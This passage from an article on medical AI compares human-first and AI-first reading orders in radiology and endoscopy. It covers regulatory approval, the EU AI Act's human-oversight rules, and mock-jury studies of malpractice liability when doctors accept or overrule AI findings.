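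Neither study compares orders, so neither shows that answering first would have preserved the endoscopists' skills. Both are relevant to a hospital that plans to display AI output all the time. A radiologist who answers first keeps practising and leaves a record of her unaided performance. Endoscopists would probably have to inspect the bowel twice to get the same protection, so occasional days without AI are more practical for them.

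### What approvals and the law require

A hospital's choice of order also depends on what the software is approved for. Gleeson, Revel and colleagues (2023) write in *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a European Society of Thoracic Imaging guide, that companies had validated most commercial algorithms as concurrent readers (AI-first) or second readers (human-first). At that time, no system was licensed as a first reader, with the radiologist checking only its results. They warn that junior radiologists on call might still use second-reader software as a first reader.

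Those limits don't apply to all medical AI. Sánchez describes a system for diabetic eye disease that, in a trial of 900 people, met the targets agreed with the American regulator with no specialist checking its readings.

Approval of a tool for use in one order is limited evidence of how it will perform in another. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement by radiology societies from several countries, notes that the way readers use an algorithm may affect how researchers should analyse its performance. The breast ultrasound study found a difference between orders, so a hospital that buys second-reader software and shows the output from the start can't rely on tests done in the approved order.

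The European Union's AI Act is less specific. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or override its output. The article does not specify whether they should form their own view first. Either order could comply, because a radiologist is equally free to override the heatmap whether it appears with the X-ray or afterwards.

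The Act is stricter about identifying people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This keeps their judgements separate, but both people may already know which match the AI proposed.

### Mock juries

Lawsuits take years and most settle out of court, so researchers have asked members of the public to play jurors. Bernstein, Baird and others published two such experiments. In both, a radiologist is being sued for missing something serious, and participants decide whether the radiologist met the duty of care to the patient. If not, they side with the plaintiff.

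The earlier paper appeared in the journal NEJM AI in 2025 and tested what happens when an AI agrees or disagrees with the radiologist. One set of 652 participants read about a missed brain bleed and another set of 682 about a missed cancer. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the shares who sided with the plaintiff:

| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Cancer |
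|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had found, the share of participants siding with the plaintiff was nearly 17 points higher than when no AI was used. The share did not change significantly if the AI had also missed the bleed. Telling participants about the AI's false alarms removed the increase for the brain bleed but had less effect for cancer. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic and feel more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts it once they know that it makes mistakes.

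The later paper, *The radiologist-AI workflow and the risk of medical malpractice claims*, appeared in Nature Health in March 2026 and tested the order directly. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 participants read about a radiologist whose report missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. The case had two versions, both with the same wrong report. In one, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read the scan before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards.

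Participants sided with the plaintiff in 106 of 142 cases (about 75%) when the radiologist had read the scan once, and in 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist had read it twice. These counts come from AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), which mistakenly reverses the result in one sentence. Carey compares the 53% with 56.3% for a radiologist who used no AI, a figure that matches the control group of the 2025 experiment. The 2026 experiment had only two groups, so it can't show by itself that reading twice removes the whole penalty.

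The reason for the difference is unclear. Carey's article suggests that jurors punish doctors who seem to rubber-stamp the AI's finding, but the radiologist in this story had rejected that finding. Jurors may value a judgement made without the AI, or they may give credit for looking twice. Testing a version in which the radiologist saw the AI's flag during both readings would help to separate these explanations. The participants read a short story online, whereas real jurors hear experts and lawyers from both sides.

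#### Doctors who reject an AI's treatment advice

People also blame doctors for rejecting an AI in fields other than radiology and in countries other than the United States. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, described a doctor who chose a chemotherapy dose after consulting an AI and whose patient was then harmed. They analysed ratings from 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The physicians matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint.

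When the AI recommended the standard dose, all three groups considered it more reasonable to accept the advice than to reject it. American adults rated accepting it 5.45 out of 7 and rejecting it 4.74. Some of this gap may reflect the dose, because a doctor who rejected the advice also departed from standard care. But the AI's agreement also seems to give a doctor some protection for the same treatment. American adults rated giving a non-standard dose 5.16 when the AI had recommended it and 4.74 when the doctor gave it against the AI's advice. German physicians made a similar distinction, but German laypeople did not.

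### Where avoiding blame and avoiding mistakes diverge

The jury results give a hospital a reason to choose the human-first order even where AI-first is more accurate. In the Nature Health experiment, participants were 1.4 times as likely to blame the radiologist who read once as the one who read twice. Suppose every missed bleed that the AI had flagged went to trial and real jurors decided the same way. Radiologists who read first could then miss about 40% more of these bleeds, leaving more patients with brain damage, and still lose no more cases than radiologists who saw the flag from the start.

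Radiologists who see the flag first instead have an incentive to accept it, whatever they think. Baird told Penn State that disagreeing with an AI has become too risky, and that patients suffer anxiety and needless tests as a result. If half of an AI's alarms are false, a radiologist who accepts them all will never have to defend overruling a correct one, but half the patients with an alarm will have unnecessary follow-up. An accuracy measure that weights every mistake equally would count those accepted false alarms as overreliance, but the mock juries considered only missed diagnoses.

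Reading twice also takes time. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein says each practice has to weigh the extra reading time against the lower legal risk. Longer waits can also harm patients, and their cases would not appear in a comparison of verdicts on scans that had already been read.

A hospital may be able to reduce blame without changing the order of reading. When participants learned that half the AI's alarms were false, 48.8% sided against the radiologist who had overruled it, close to the 52.9% for the radiologist who read twice. Although the figures come from separate experiments, they suggest that good records of the AI's error rates could help a radiologist's defence about as much as a second reading, if the court lets the jury hear them.

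The human-first order could also expose a radiologist to a kind of blame that neither jury experiment tested. Suppose she records a bleed, the AI finds nothing, and she changes her report to match. The bleed turns out to be real, and the file shows that she was right before she saw the AI's answer. She might have made the same mistake in the AI-first order, but the patient's lawyer would have no earlier answer to show the jury.
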